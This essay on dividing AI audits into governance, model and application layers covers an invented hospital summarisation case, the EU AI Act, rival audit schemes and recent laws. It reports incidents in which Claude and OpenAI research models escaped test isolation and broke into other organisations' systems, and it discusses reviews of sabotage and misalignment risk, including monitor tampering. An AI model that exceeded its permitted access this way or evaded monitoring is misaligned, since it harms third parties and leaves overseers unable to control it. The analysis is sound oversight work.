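| Report on the model's properties and limits | Model auditor | Provider | What to retrain, and which uses to rule out in licences |
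| The same report | Model auditor | Downstream developer and application auditor | How to design the product around the model's weaknesses, and whether the developer has done enough |
| Confirmation that the provider has a plan for monitoring after release | Governance auditor | Application auditor | How far to rely on continuous monitoring |
| Output logs and their effects on users | Application auditor | Provider | How to redesign the model and revise its model card |
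| Records of how the provider handled this feedback | Provider | Governance auditor | Whether to recommend changes to the provider's procedures |

Most of this information passes with the model from its provider to the people who build on it. The output logs go back to the provider. They are harder to use because they record what a product did but not whether it was right, so someone has to compare the outputs with a reliable source before the provider can learn anything from them. A provider would also receive logs only from products that have an application audit.

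According to Mökander and colleagues, the governance auditor checks how far the provider's development process includes ways to use feedback from application audits. The auditor does not have to judge the logs, but should test whether the process works in practice by picking some reports and finding out what happened to them.

### An invented example: a hospital tool that summarises patient records

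The following case and its figures are invented. A provider sells access to version 3.1 of a general-purpose language model. A software company uses it to build a tool that reads a patient's record and writes a one-page summary for hospital doctors. The provider's list of intended uses permits medical summaries as long as staff can open the original record.

The model auditor writes documents of different lengths, puts 20 important facts in each, and counts how many the model's summaries omit. The omission rate rises with document length. The provider publishes the results in the model card, with a separate rate for each range of lengths.

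The software company has tested its tool only on short sample records, where it omitted 1% of the important facts. The application auditor reads the model card and asks the hospital how long its real records are:

| Length of record | Facts omitted in the model audit | Share of the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 pages | 1% | 50% |
| 11–50 pages | 3% | 30% |
| 51–200 pages | 12% | 20% |

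If every record contains the same number of important facts, the tool would omit this share of them:

0.5 × 1% + 0.3 × 3% + 0.2 × 12% = 3.8%

That omission rate is nearly four times the rate in the company's own test. The longest records, which tend to belong to the sickest patients, account for almost two thirds of the omissions. At the auditor's request, the company limits the tool to records of up to 50 pages, and hospital staff summarise the longer ones themselves. This lowers the expected omission rate to 1.75%.

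After launch, a monitoring program compares each summary with the allergies listed in the hospital's pharmacy database. In three months the tool summarises the records of 4,000 patients who each have one known allergy. At a rate of 1.75%, it should miss about 70 of these allergies, but it misses 180, far more than chance would explain.

For 1,000 of the patients, the allergy appears only once in the record, perhaps in an old letter. These patients account for 150 of the 180 missed allergies. The tool therefore misses 15% of allergies that appear once and 1% of the others. The model auditor did not find this difference because most facts in the test documents appeared several times, as diagnoses usually do in real records.

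The company quickly changes the tool to copy allergies straight from the pharmacy database. This protects the hospital's patients but leaves the fault in the model. The application auditor sends the provider the counts, the model's version number, the tool's settings and made-up records that reproduce the fault without revealing anything about real patients.

The provider's engineers confirm the fault, retrain the model and release version 3.2. The model auditor extends its test to cover facts that appear only once, and finds that the model now omits 4% of them. The provider puts this figure in the model card and warns developers not to rely on summaries alone for information such as allergies. Before the company moves its tool to version 3.2, the application auditor repeats the earlier tests, because retraining may have made the model worse at something else.

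At the next governance audit, the auditor traces the allergy report through the provider's records. The report had stayed in a customer-support queue for five weeks because nobody had the job of passing safety problems to the engineers. During those weeks, the provider signed up two more medical software companies without telling them about the fault. The auditor recommends that the provider name a person to receive such reports and set a deadline for warning other customers.

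### What goes unnoticed when a link is missing

Now suppose that one link in the hospital case fails and the others still work:

- **The list of intended uses never reaches the application auditor.** The auditor does not know that staff must be able to open the original record. If the company later removes that button to simplify the screen, the auditor has no reason to object.
- **The model auditor's report stays with the provider's engineers.** The company's 1% result looks like good evidence, and the tool goes on sale without a page limit. Monitoring may reveal the omissions, but by then doctors have been using the summaries.
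- **Nobody checks the provider's plan for monitoring.** When the company finds the missed allergies, it discovers that the provider keeps no record of which version of the model handled which request. It cannot tell whether the fault was always there or began with an update.
- **The monitoring results never go back to the provider.** The hospital's patients are safe, but version 3.2 has the same fault as version 3.1. The model auditor goes on using a test that cannot detect it.
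- **The provider retrains the model but does not revise the model card.** Developers who still use version 3.1 do not know that they should replace it, and those who use version 3.2 may assume that it misses nothing.
- **The governance auditor does not trace the report.** The provider's managers never learn about the five-week delay, and the next report may wait just as long.

When information doesn't reach the application auditor, monitoring can still find some of the resulting problems later, but only after patients have been harmed. A discovery that isn't reported back to the provider stays within one hospital. If 40 other medical products use the same model, their developers each have to find the fault themselves, and some may have no pharmacy database to compare with.

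### What the links need to work

The allergy report was useful partly because it identified the model's version and the tool's settings. If it had named only the model's brand, the engineers could have examined the wrong version. Documents have versions too, and in early 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses risks from advanced AI, reviewed two versions of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR published a separate review of each version and explained how the reviews differed. It also promised a further update if the public version of the report contained changes that materially affected its opinion.

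Findings should also come with the assumptions behind them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the open internet. Anyone using the results of such a test needs to know that the test depends on isolation, and who confirmed that the isolation worked.

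Each finding needs an expiry rule, because its assumptions are of little use unless someone notices when they fail. In the hospital case, the auditor could write that the 1.75% estimate applies only to version 3.1 and records of up to 50 pages. The estimate would lapse if the company changed the model or raised the page limit, or if monitoring found an omission rate above 2%. An expiry date alone would be weaker, because the company could raise the limit the day after the audit. The rule would also detect some configuration drift.

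A finding can also cover models that do not exist yet, if its conditions are clear enough. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic extended its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to future models within a stated scope. An auditor who receives such a finding has to check whether the new model is within that scope.

The sender also needs permission to share the evidence. A hospital cannot simply send patient records to a provider, and a provider may regard its test methods as trade secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence can be withheld. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, and let it share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most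 informative, to protect confidential information that could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Other auditors can see from the table what kind of evidence is missing, but they cannot use it to check METR's reasoning.

Preparing records for an outsider can reveal incidents that a developer's own search missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking tests and found three of the four incidents. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

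The three audits need a coordinator, but the three-layered proposal doesn't name one. Mökander and colleagues expect that different organisations may carry out the audits, because a governance auditor needs to understand companies, a model auditor needs to understand machine learning, and an application auditor may need to understand medicine. They suggest using existing institutions where possible, such as the bodies that already test medical devices. Using specialists makes sense for the quality of each audit, but it also creates more handovers between organisations where a report can be held up.

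The provider could coordinate the audits, since it deals with every customer, but it has a commercial reason to delay reporting bad news. A medical regulator could make the software company report faults but might have no authority over the provider. The governance auditor comes closest to filling the role but may visit only once a year, which is too infrequent to act in time on a report about missed allergies. The coordinator would at least need a list of unresolved findings and the authority to ask why they are unresolved.

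### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how a conclusion about a company can depend on a finding about its models. The report, published in August, assesses the danger of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", which Anthropic used only internally and which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

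One section deals with misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic first makes a claim about the models, that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Other claims concern the company's controls. For example, Anthropic argues that its measures would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment, and describes how it monitors its staff's use of the models.

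In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

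METR's conclusion that the risk is low therefore holds only while the models lack the abilities they would need to cause a catastrophe. If Anthropic trains a model that has those abilities, the risk might still be low, but Anthropic would need a different argument to show that, probably one based on stronger evidence about its safeguards. Models could gain these abilities quickly, since Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale".

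An expiry rule for this conclusion should depend on tests of each new model, including models the company keeps for internal use. A rule tied to public releases would have missed Model 2. However, Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, so the condition could fail without anyone noticing.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. However, METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the risk from AI that automates AI research. Crossing it would not overturn the verdict on misalignment, but the disagreement shows that a company and its reviewer can differ about whether a capability limit still holds. An expiry rule should specify who decides in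 such cases.

The October review was fairly light, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report and relied on the company's account of its tests and controls. But that version included examples left out of the public one, which led them to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A downstream developer with only the public version could easily have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it but made no redactions, so the warning reached the public.

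### Whether dividing the work lets everyone disclaim responsibility

In the hospital example, everyone cooperates once the fault is found. Research on AI supply chains gives reasons to doubt that this would usually happen. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes an "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see who else is involved. A company generally knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones they deal with, but little beyond that.

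The provider of the hospital's model therefore knows how it trained the model but not how long the hospital's records are. The software company is in the opposite position. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably. They add that model cards and similar documents are of limited help, because each describes one point in the chain and not the connections between the companies.

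They also argue that providers use standard contracts to disclaim legal responsibility for what happens when customers use their services, while reserving the right to change or withdraw those services at will. A small software company can do little about this because it may depend entirely on its provider, which has many other customers and would lose little if one left.

David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). The engineers often felt that the questions in responsible AI guidelines were not theirs to answer. Software developers build systems from ready-made modules, and many of the engineers thought these questions belonged to whoever had worked on the system before them or would work on it next.

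The criticism also applies to three-layered auditing, though neither paper is about it. If a patient has a serious reaction because the tool missed an allergy, the provider can point to its model card, the software company to the provider's tests, and the hospital to the application audit. Three favourable reports could make these excuses more convincing. The chain may also contain companies that no audit covers. Suppose a scanning service turns the hospital's old letters into text and misreads "penicillin". The application auditor might notice the missing allergy, but the scheme doesn't require anyone to audit the scanning service.

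Mökander and colleagues again reply that a provider remains responsible for reasonably foreseeable risks at the stages it controls. On this view, the provider and the software company are both responsible for the omitted allergies, and neither is excused by the other's failure. The provider had to test for omissions and report them because it could foresee that customers would summarise long documents. The software company could find out how long the records were, so it had to design the tool accordingly.

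The links also help extend the accountability horizon. The software company learns something from the model auditor's report that it could not have seen for itself, as does the provider from the monitoring results. Cobbe and colleagues suggest other ways to extend the horizon, such as requiring providers to find out who their customers are and what they intend to do, much as banks must. They warn that such checks reveal only one or two steps of the chain.

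Passing findings between audits does more to fill gaps in knowledge than to correct unequal power. A provider can learn from a report that its model misses allergies, but the report cannot force it to retrain the model or warn other customers. Mökander and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on people at each level who want good governance or have incentives to provide it. Where those incentives are weak, contracts and laws have to supply them.

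### What the EU AI Act requires providers to tell developers

Cobbe and colleagues worried that the EU's AI Act would make the wrong company responsible for an AI system's training and testing. Under the draft they examined, a customer who used a system for a purpose its provider had not intended could become responsible for both, with no way to check either, while the company that had done the work would have faced no obligations.

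The final Act, adopted in 2024, places a duty on the provider of the model. Under Article 53, anyone who provides a general-purpose model must give information about it to companies that intend to build it into their own AI systems, and must keep that information up to date. It has to give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. An annex sets out the minimum contents, which include:

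- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of AI system it can be part of
- the licence and the rules on acceptable use
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means needed to build the model into a product, such as instructions for use
- the type and origin of the training data, where applicable, and how the provider selected and prepared it.

This duty has applied since August 2025. It does not cover providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as a systemic risk.

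The Act therefore makes part of the scheme's first link compulsory. A provider has to say what its model is for, whether or not anyone audits it. The hospital's software company would also learn the maximum document length the model accepts. But the annex does not specifically require the provider to report how many facts the model omits at each length. The company could argue that it has no good understanding of the model's limitations without those figures. The provider might answer that the figures are confidential, since the Act lets it protect trade secrets.

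Article 53 also does not require the software company to tell the provider about the missed allergies, or the provider to investigate them. Other parts of the Act deal with reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but a fault that a pharmacist catches in time may not count as one. The provider may never hear about such a fault unless its contract with the software company requires the company to report it.

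## Other ways to divide the work, and cases that fit no layer

Three-layered auditing divides the work roughly where one company hands a model to another, and findings can easily get lost at those handovers. Other researchers and auditors divide the work at other points. Four of their schemes fill gaps in the 2023 proposal, but each leaves out something the proposal covers.

### Model, system and governance levels

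Gomez and colleagues divide a provider's internal audits into model, system and governance levels. The model and governance levels resemble the layers of the same names. The system level covers access controls, monitoring and incident response. An auditor at this level might have a colleague break a usage rule and then time how long it takes anyone to react.

Gomez and colleagues rate the levels on three measures:

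| Level | How fast findings go out of date | Cost to the company | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | High |
| System | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Findings about models go out of date fastest because people keep inventing ways around models' refusals and providers keep changing the models. Model audits also need scarce specialists and can delay a release. But many providers already let outsiders test their models before release, so a formal audit may add less cost than the table suggests. System audits are cheaper because ordinary IT auditors have most of the necessary skills. Governance auditors rely mainly on interviews and documents.

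These differences affect how often to audit. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. They consider annual audits suitable for governance and stable system controls. Models and fast-changing controls may need a check every three or six months, although such frequent audits take a lot of staff time.

The ratings are judgements, and the last row is open to doubt. Gomez and colleagues expect a combined audit to stay valid for longer because controls at one level can make up for failures at another. That may be true of the overall verdict, but the model results inside it go out of date as quickly as they would in a separate model audit. If someone finds a new way past a model's refusals, good monitoring may limit the harm, but the refusal rate in the audit report will no longer be accurate.

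The system level improves on the 2023 proposal, which has no specialist for these controls. A system auditor can find out whether a provider would notice an attack, but the other two levels are still needed to determine how often attacks succeed and whether the provider was right to release the model.

This scheme leaves out downstream applications, because "system" means the provider's own computers and controls, not a product that another company builds. This is reasonable for Gomez and colleagues' purpose of managing catastrophic risks at the companies that train the most advanced models. But none of their auditors would discover, for example, that a hospital's summary tool omits allergies.

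### The company as a whole

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors judge the whole company, partly to avoid the abstraction errors described earlier. They want the lead auditor to combine three "lenses": models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. The first lens includes unreleased models and security controls, so it covers much of what Gomez and colleagues put at the system level.

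None of the other schemes treats computing hardware as a separate subject. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips, which provide 3 million chip-days of computing in a 30-day month, and its records account for only 2.5 million. The chips may have been idle or broken for the other 500,000 chip-days. But that time is also enough to run 20,000 chips for 25 days, possibly to train a model the auditor hasn't been told about. An auditor who tested only the models on the company's list would have no reason to ask about the unexplained chip-days.

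Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. (The access levels described earlier concern only what an auditor may see.) Their cost estimates are very uncertain:

| Assurance level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests of one system, plus the company's own statements | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
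| 2. Moderate | Months | Some access to model internals, internal records, interviews with several teams | Problems in systems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Full access, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Checks on hardware, tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

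In January 2026, they thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI, which they defined as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, and said the companies closest to the front should aim for level 2. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits.

The three-layered proposal would benefit from such labels. A hospital that reads "we found no serious weakness" needs to know whether the auditor spent three weeks testing one version or a year inside the company. The levels also make it harder for a provider to present a brief, limited check as a full audit.

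But Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only deploy other companies' models. They include companies that significantly extend a model's abilities, for instance by training it further or giving it important new tools, so some downstream developers would qualify, but most would not, including the maker of a simple medical chatbot. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits of particular high-risk uses are also necessary, so their scheme is more a complement to application audits than a replacement.

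### From the model to society

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into three layers. Capability evaluation tests the technical system, human interaction evaluation examines what happens when people use it, and systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on society, the economy and the environment. This paper is separate from the list of risks that Mökander and colleagues used.

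They argue that evaluating the risk of misinformation requires all three. A capability test can show that a chatbot is likely to give false answers, but not whether people believe them, so a tester who counts only mistakes may recommend the more harmful of two chatbots. Suppose one health chatbot is wrong in 2% of its answers, but sounds so confident that people believe 80% of the wrong ones. It misleads them in 1.6% of its answers. A more hesitant chatbot is wrong in 4% of its answers, but people believe only 30% of the wrong ones, so it misleads them in 1.2%.

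At the third layer, a researcher might study whether years of contact with such chatbots have changed how much people trust doctors. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) explains in its summary of the scheme that some of these effects appear only at scale. A company that studied its own users could easily miss them.

An impact auditor in the three-layered scheme also studies how people use a product, so the second layer mostly adds emphasis. The third adds more because it includes harms that accumulate across many products, such as lost jobs, or job applicants whom every employer rejects because all the hiring programs share one model. Somebody would still have to collect evidence from many companies, which no single developer can do.

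Weidinger and colleagues' scheme has no layer for the provider as an organisation. Evaluators using it could find that a chatbot misleads people, but not that an executive had overruled the staff who warned about it. The scheme is also for evaluation, which a developer can do on its own product, whereas an audit has to be independent.

### The Dutch government's auditors

The Netherlands Court of Audit (2021), which audits the Dutch government, developed a framework for checking the algorithms that public bodies use. It divides the work by subject:

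- governance and accountability
- models and data
- privacy
- general IT controls, such as access rights and back-ups
- ethics, which the auditors consider alongside the other four subjects.

An auditor works through questions under each heading. Some of these questions come from existing sources, such as the EU's data protection law. INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* describes a spreadsheet version that lets auditors pick out the questions on a particular principle, such as fairness. The Court issued a second version of the framework in 2024 and has used its approach on real government systems, whereas nobody appears to have applied all three layers of the 2023 proposal in this way.

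If the work is divided by subject, one team can investigate every part of a problem. When a benefits office's software wrongly flags people for fraud, for example, the team can examine the data, find out who approved the software and check who could change its settings. In the three-layered scheme, different auditors might handle these tasks.

Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, call the framework very detailed but criticise it for not dealing with AI's effect on human rights in general, and for placing bias under "models and data" along with much else. They would prefer separate headings for bias and fairness, and for robustness and safety.

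The framework also starts from the public body that uses an algorithm. If the benefits office builds its software on a language model from a foreign company, the Court can question the office but may have no way to question the company. In that case, it can check how carefully the office chose the model, but has to accept much of the model's history without verifying it.

### Harm before there is a product

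In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, with fewer safeguards than it uses for its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models bypassed controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was mainly responsible.

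Later that month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the first three of the four incidents mentioned earlier, in which Claude models reached other organisations' systems during tests. Chan's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that one of the models was an internal research model. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic told them.

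An application auditor would have had no product to examine. A model audit might not have taken place either, because Mökander and colleagues schedule it before a model's release and OpenAI had no plan to release this one. An earlier audit would not have been enough, because the harm happened during a test of what the models could do, and the auditor's own tests could have caused it.

That leaves the governance audit, which Mökander and colleagues say should cover high-risk projects that a provider keeps private. OpenAI's account describes a kind of failure that a governance auditor should look for. One of its teams noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The leaders who responded to a related security incident in early July did not realise how significant the agents' activity was, and the tests resumed after some repairs. An auditor could have checked whether a warning from one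 team reliably reached the people who could stop a test.

The auditor would also have needed someone to check whether the test environment was really closed. The 2023 article does not assign this job to anyone, but Gomez and colleagues' system auditor would be well suited to it. In 2025, Gomez and colleagues had already warned that outside auditors and evaluators were largely ignoring the risks of models that companies use internally before release. Anthropic's incidents involved another company's test environment, so the check would have had to cover that supplier too.

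Brundage and colleagues' approach also handles this case well because it explicitly includes internal systems. They had already written in January 2026 that a model can cause harm even if its developer never releases it. But a ChatGPT audit at assurance level 1 would have revealed almost nothing about the research model. A level 2 auditor could have read incident records and interviewed several teams, but might still have sampled the wrong systems.

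The other two schemes offer less. Weidinger and colleagues treat capability tests as a way to discover risks, and their scheme has no layer for checking the organisation that runs the tests. The Dutch auditors ask relevant questions about access rights, but their job is to audit the government.

An occasional auditor is also unlikely to stop an intrusion in progress. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about seven weeks after the company's staff saw the first signs. Even the quick, unscheduled reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. Auditors can find weaknesses beforehand, but the company needs its own monitoring to catch an intrusion in time.

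Two changes to the three-layered scheme could address much of this problem. The governance audit could include system checks by someone who understands computer security. And a model's first risky use inside the company, such as the first time staff give it hacking tools, could trigger an audit, as a planned release does.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model's provider has published its parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China investigated how American companies use Chinese open-weight models and published their report in November.

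Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese models help the company handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none.

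An auditor could examine Airbnb's assistant much like any other application. If the auditor found that it gives wrong advice about refunds to guests who write in Portuguese, Airbnb could correct its own version. But no contract obliges Alibaba to listen to Airbnb or to warn other users, and an American governance auditor has no obvious way into Alibaba's offices.

The model audit, by contrast, may become easier. Anyone can test a downloaded model or alter its parameters without the provider's permission. NIST has tested such models, and the committees report that it judged one from the Chinese company Zhipu to be the best at hacking of any open-weight model released so far. But a download does not usually include the training data, so an auditor may still be unable to explain a fault.

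Safeguards also matter less in these audits, because the provider can't stop people from removing them. The committees say that someone could strip them from the Zhipu model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. A model auditor should therefore concentrate on what the model can do without safeguards.

Auditors can also have difficulty working out which model a product contains. As the committees point out, a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Comparing cryptographic fingerprints identifies only unaltered copies. For the rest, the auditor has to rely on the company's records of what it downloaded and changed. Spending records are a poor guide when the model costs nothing, and DoorDash's figure of 25 leaves out any model family below the $5,000 threshold.

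The two committees have the political aim of reducing American companies' dependence on China. They accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. But a model is difficult to trace regardless of which country it comes from, and an auditor in Brazil would have the same trouble with an American one.

Mökander and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2023, noting that people keep retraining open-source models and uploading the new versions, which makes it hard to say when and where an audit should be compulsory. Brundage and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their proposal to models whose parameters are not public. Under Gomez and colleagues' scheme, Alibaba's internal auditors could check the company's procedures but would report to its board, not to Airbnb.

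Schemes that need less from the provider work better here. Evaluators following Weidinger and colleagues' scheme could test a downloaded model and study the people who use Airbnb's assistant. The Dutch questions fit particularly well, although the Court wrote them for public bodies. An auditor could ask Airbnb who chose the model, which version it runs, who can change it and what data it receives.

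An audit of a product built on open weights can remain valid for longer, because a downloaded copy of a model stays the same until the company that runs it makes a change. By contrast, a provider can alter or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as happened to the models Facchini tested.

### Agents from the company that trained them

Brundage and colleagues observe that developers of frontier models often build them into their own products. A provider that sells a travel-booking agent, for example, is also the application's developer, so all three audits concern one company.

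This makes some things simpler. The provider knows how it trained the model and how the agent behaves in use, and it can't blame a supplier or a customer for a fault in its own design. One audit team could trace a problem through the whole company. If the agent books flights for the wrong day, the team might find that the model confuses American and European dates, that the agent buys tickets without asking the customer to confirm, and that a manager removed the confirmation step to increase sales.

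The functionality auditor compares the product's purpose with the provider's list of intended uses. If the same company writes both, this check is weaker, because the company can add a use such as "booking travel" to the list. The auditor would need to see when the company added it and what evidence it had at the time, so the dated record of development from the governance audit would matter more than usual.

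The company also loses an outside critic. An independent travel firm that bought a faulty model would have a reason to complain and might switch to another provider. A product team inside the provider has to complain to colleagues, perhaps under the same manager, so a governance auditor should check what happens to the team's complaints.

The boundary between model and application can also be unclear. OpenAI says it both trains and deploys systems in which several agents work together through a communication tool. If a provider trains a model to use the tools its product will contain, testing the model without them may reveal little about the agent. The model auditor should then test it with the tools as well, and the application auditor can concentrate on purpose, legality and effects on customers.

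Brundage and colleagues' whole-company audit suits this case best, because it involves no handover between companies in which findings could be lost. Gomez and colleagues' levels cover the agent's technical controls but not its effects on travellers. Weidinger and colleagues' human interaction layer would cover those effects. The Dutch framework would apply if a government department used the agent.

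A new boundary appears when another organisation buys the agent and sets it up. A hospital, for example, might connect it to patient records and let it send emails without approval. The risk would then come from the hospital's choice, even though the provider built everything the hospital bought.

### Whether downstream companies need a governance audit too

The hospital's decision and Airbnb's choice of model are both governance decisions by organizations that did not train the model. Mökander and colleagues left out a fourth audit, of downstream developers' procedures, because there are so many of them.

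Such an audit can be inexpensive. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest kind, and the kind that causes the least friction and stays valid the longest. Those ratings describe audits inside leading AI companies, but an audit of a small developer should be simpler. Suppose 1,000 companies build on a model and a basic governance audit costs $20,000. Auditing all of them would cost $20 million, far more than a level 1 audit of the provider, but auditing only the 50 whose products could do the most harm would cost $1 million.

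Mökander and colleagues already accept this kind of selection for application audits, so the number of companies is a weak reason to rule out the fourth audit. One governance audit can also cover many products. An auditor at DoorDash could check the procedure the company used to approve all 25 model families, whereas an application auditor would have to examine the products built on them one at a time.

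Ontario's experience with AI scribes supports the idea of a fourth audit. The Auditor General found out why doctors were being offered inaccurate scribes by examining the province's purchasing agency. An audit limited to developers would have missed the cause, so the fourth audit should also cover organisations that choose AI products for others to use.

Such audits could easily become a formality, especially at small firms that can download template policies and change the company name. They would also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more customers. And they provide little evidence of whether a product works, so a company with excellent procedures would still need an application audit if its product could do serious harm.

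A cheaper option is to add a few governance questions to the application audit. The auditor already has to check that the developer can monitor its product and fix failures, and could also ask who chose the model, who may change it and who receives reports of faults. This is probably enough for a company with one product. A separate governance audit is easier to justify for companies that run many AI products and for those that modify open-weight models, whose original providers may be out of reach.

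## Whether the three audits can be carried out

Adding a fourth audit is of little use if nobody can carry out the first three. Mökander and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that their scheme needed institutions that did not yet exist, and that an audit can be no better than the organisation that carries it out. Since then, governments and companies have begun to put part of the scheme in place, mainly the audit of the provider, but they have done much less about auditing the products.

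### What laws and pledges now require

Companies can refuse an audit that the law does not require. When Mökander and colleagues wrote their paper, the EU's AI Act was still a draft. They thought its rules for high-risk applications resembled application audits, but found nothing in it like a governance audit or a model audit. They warned that without those two audits, the Act was unlikely to provide adequate safeguards.

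The final Act goes further by requiring providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, including by deliberately attacking them, and to assess and reduce the risks. But providers can do this work themselves, so it does not amount to an independent audit. A voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show that they comply with the Act, calls for tests by independent outsiders, with exceptions for cases such as when a provider looks for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one.

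The table separates legal duties from voluntary pledges:

| Law or pledge | Status | Provider | Model | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duty (rules for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Risk management for the most powerful models, without an independent audit | Tests by the provider; the European Commission may also test | Conformity assessment for certain high-risk systems |
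| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Internal checks on risk management | Tests by outsiders, with exceptions | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Duty since January 2026 | Published safety framework, no audit | Published summaries of risk assessments, no audit | Nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Duty from January 2027 | As in California | As in California | Nothing |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Duty; audits from January 2028 | Annual independent audit | Published summaries, which the auditor checks for compliance | Nothing |
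| New York City's Local Law 144 | Duty | Nothing | Nothing | Independent bias audit of hiring software |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor checks the company's controls | Company monitors its models, and the auditor checks the monitoring | Nothing |

No row of the table has an independent audit in all three columns. A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the Act's requirements, and the developer can often carry it out alone. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, confirms that neither California nor New York State requires independent audits.

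*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that California instead trusts companies to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. The report concludes that the state will need a stronger system of outside assessment.

The European Commission has powers that no private auditor has. Since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by their models during tests.

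An investigation could help settle whether the Act covers models that a company is still testing. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such tests. If they are right, European law does least about the internal models that caused much of the harm in those incidents. Investigators also usually arrive after a suspected breach, when an auditor should already have visited.

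### What the Illinois auditor will check

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of companies that train the most advanced models. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 1 January 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage.

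Each developer must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether the company has complied with the law and to assess its internal controls. The auditor must explain every deviation in a report and recommend improvements.

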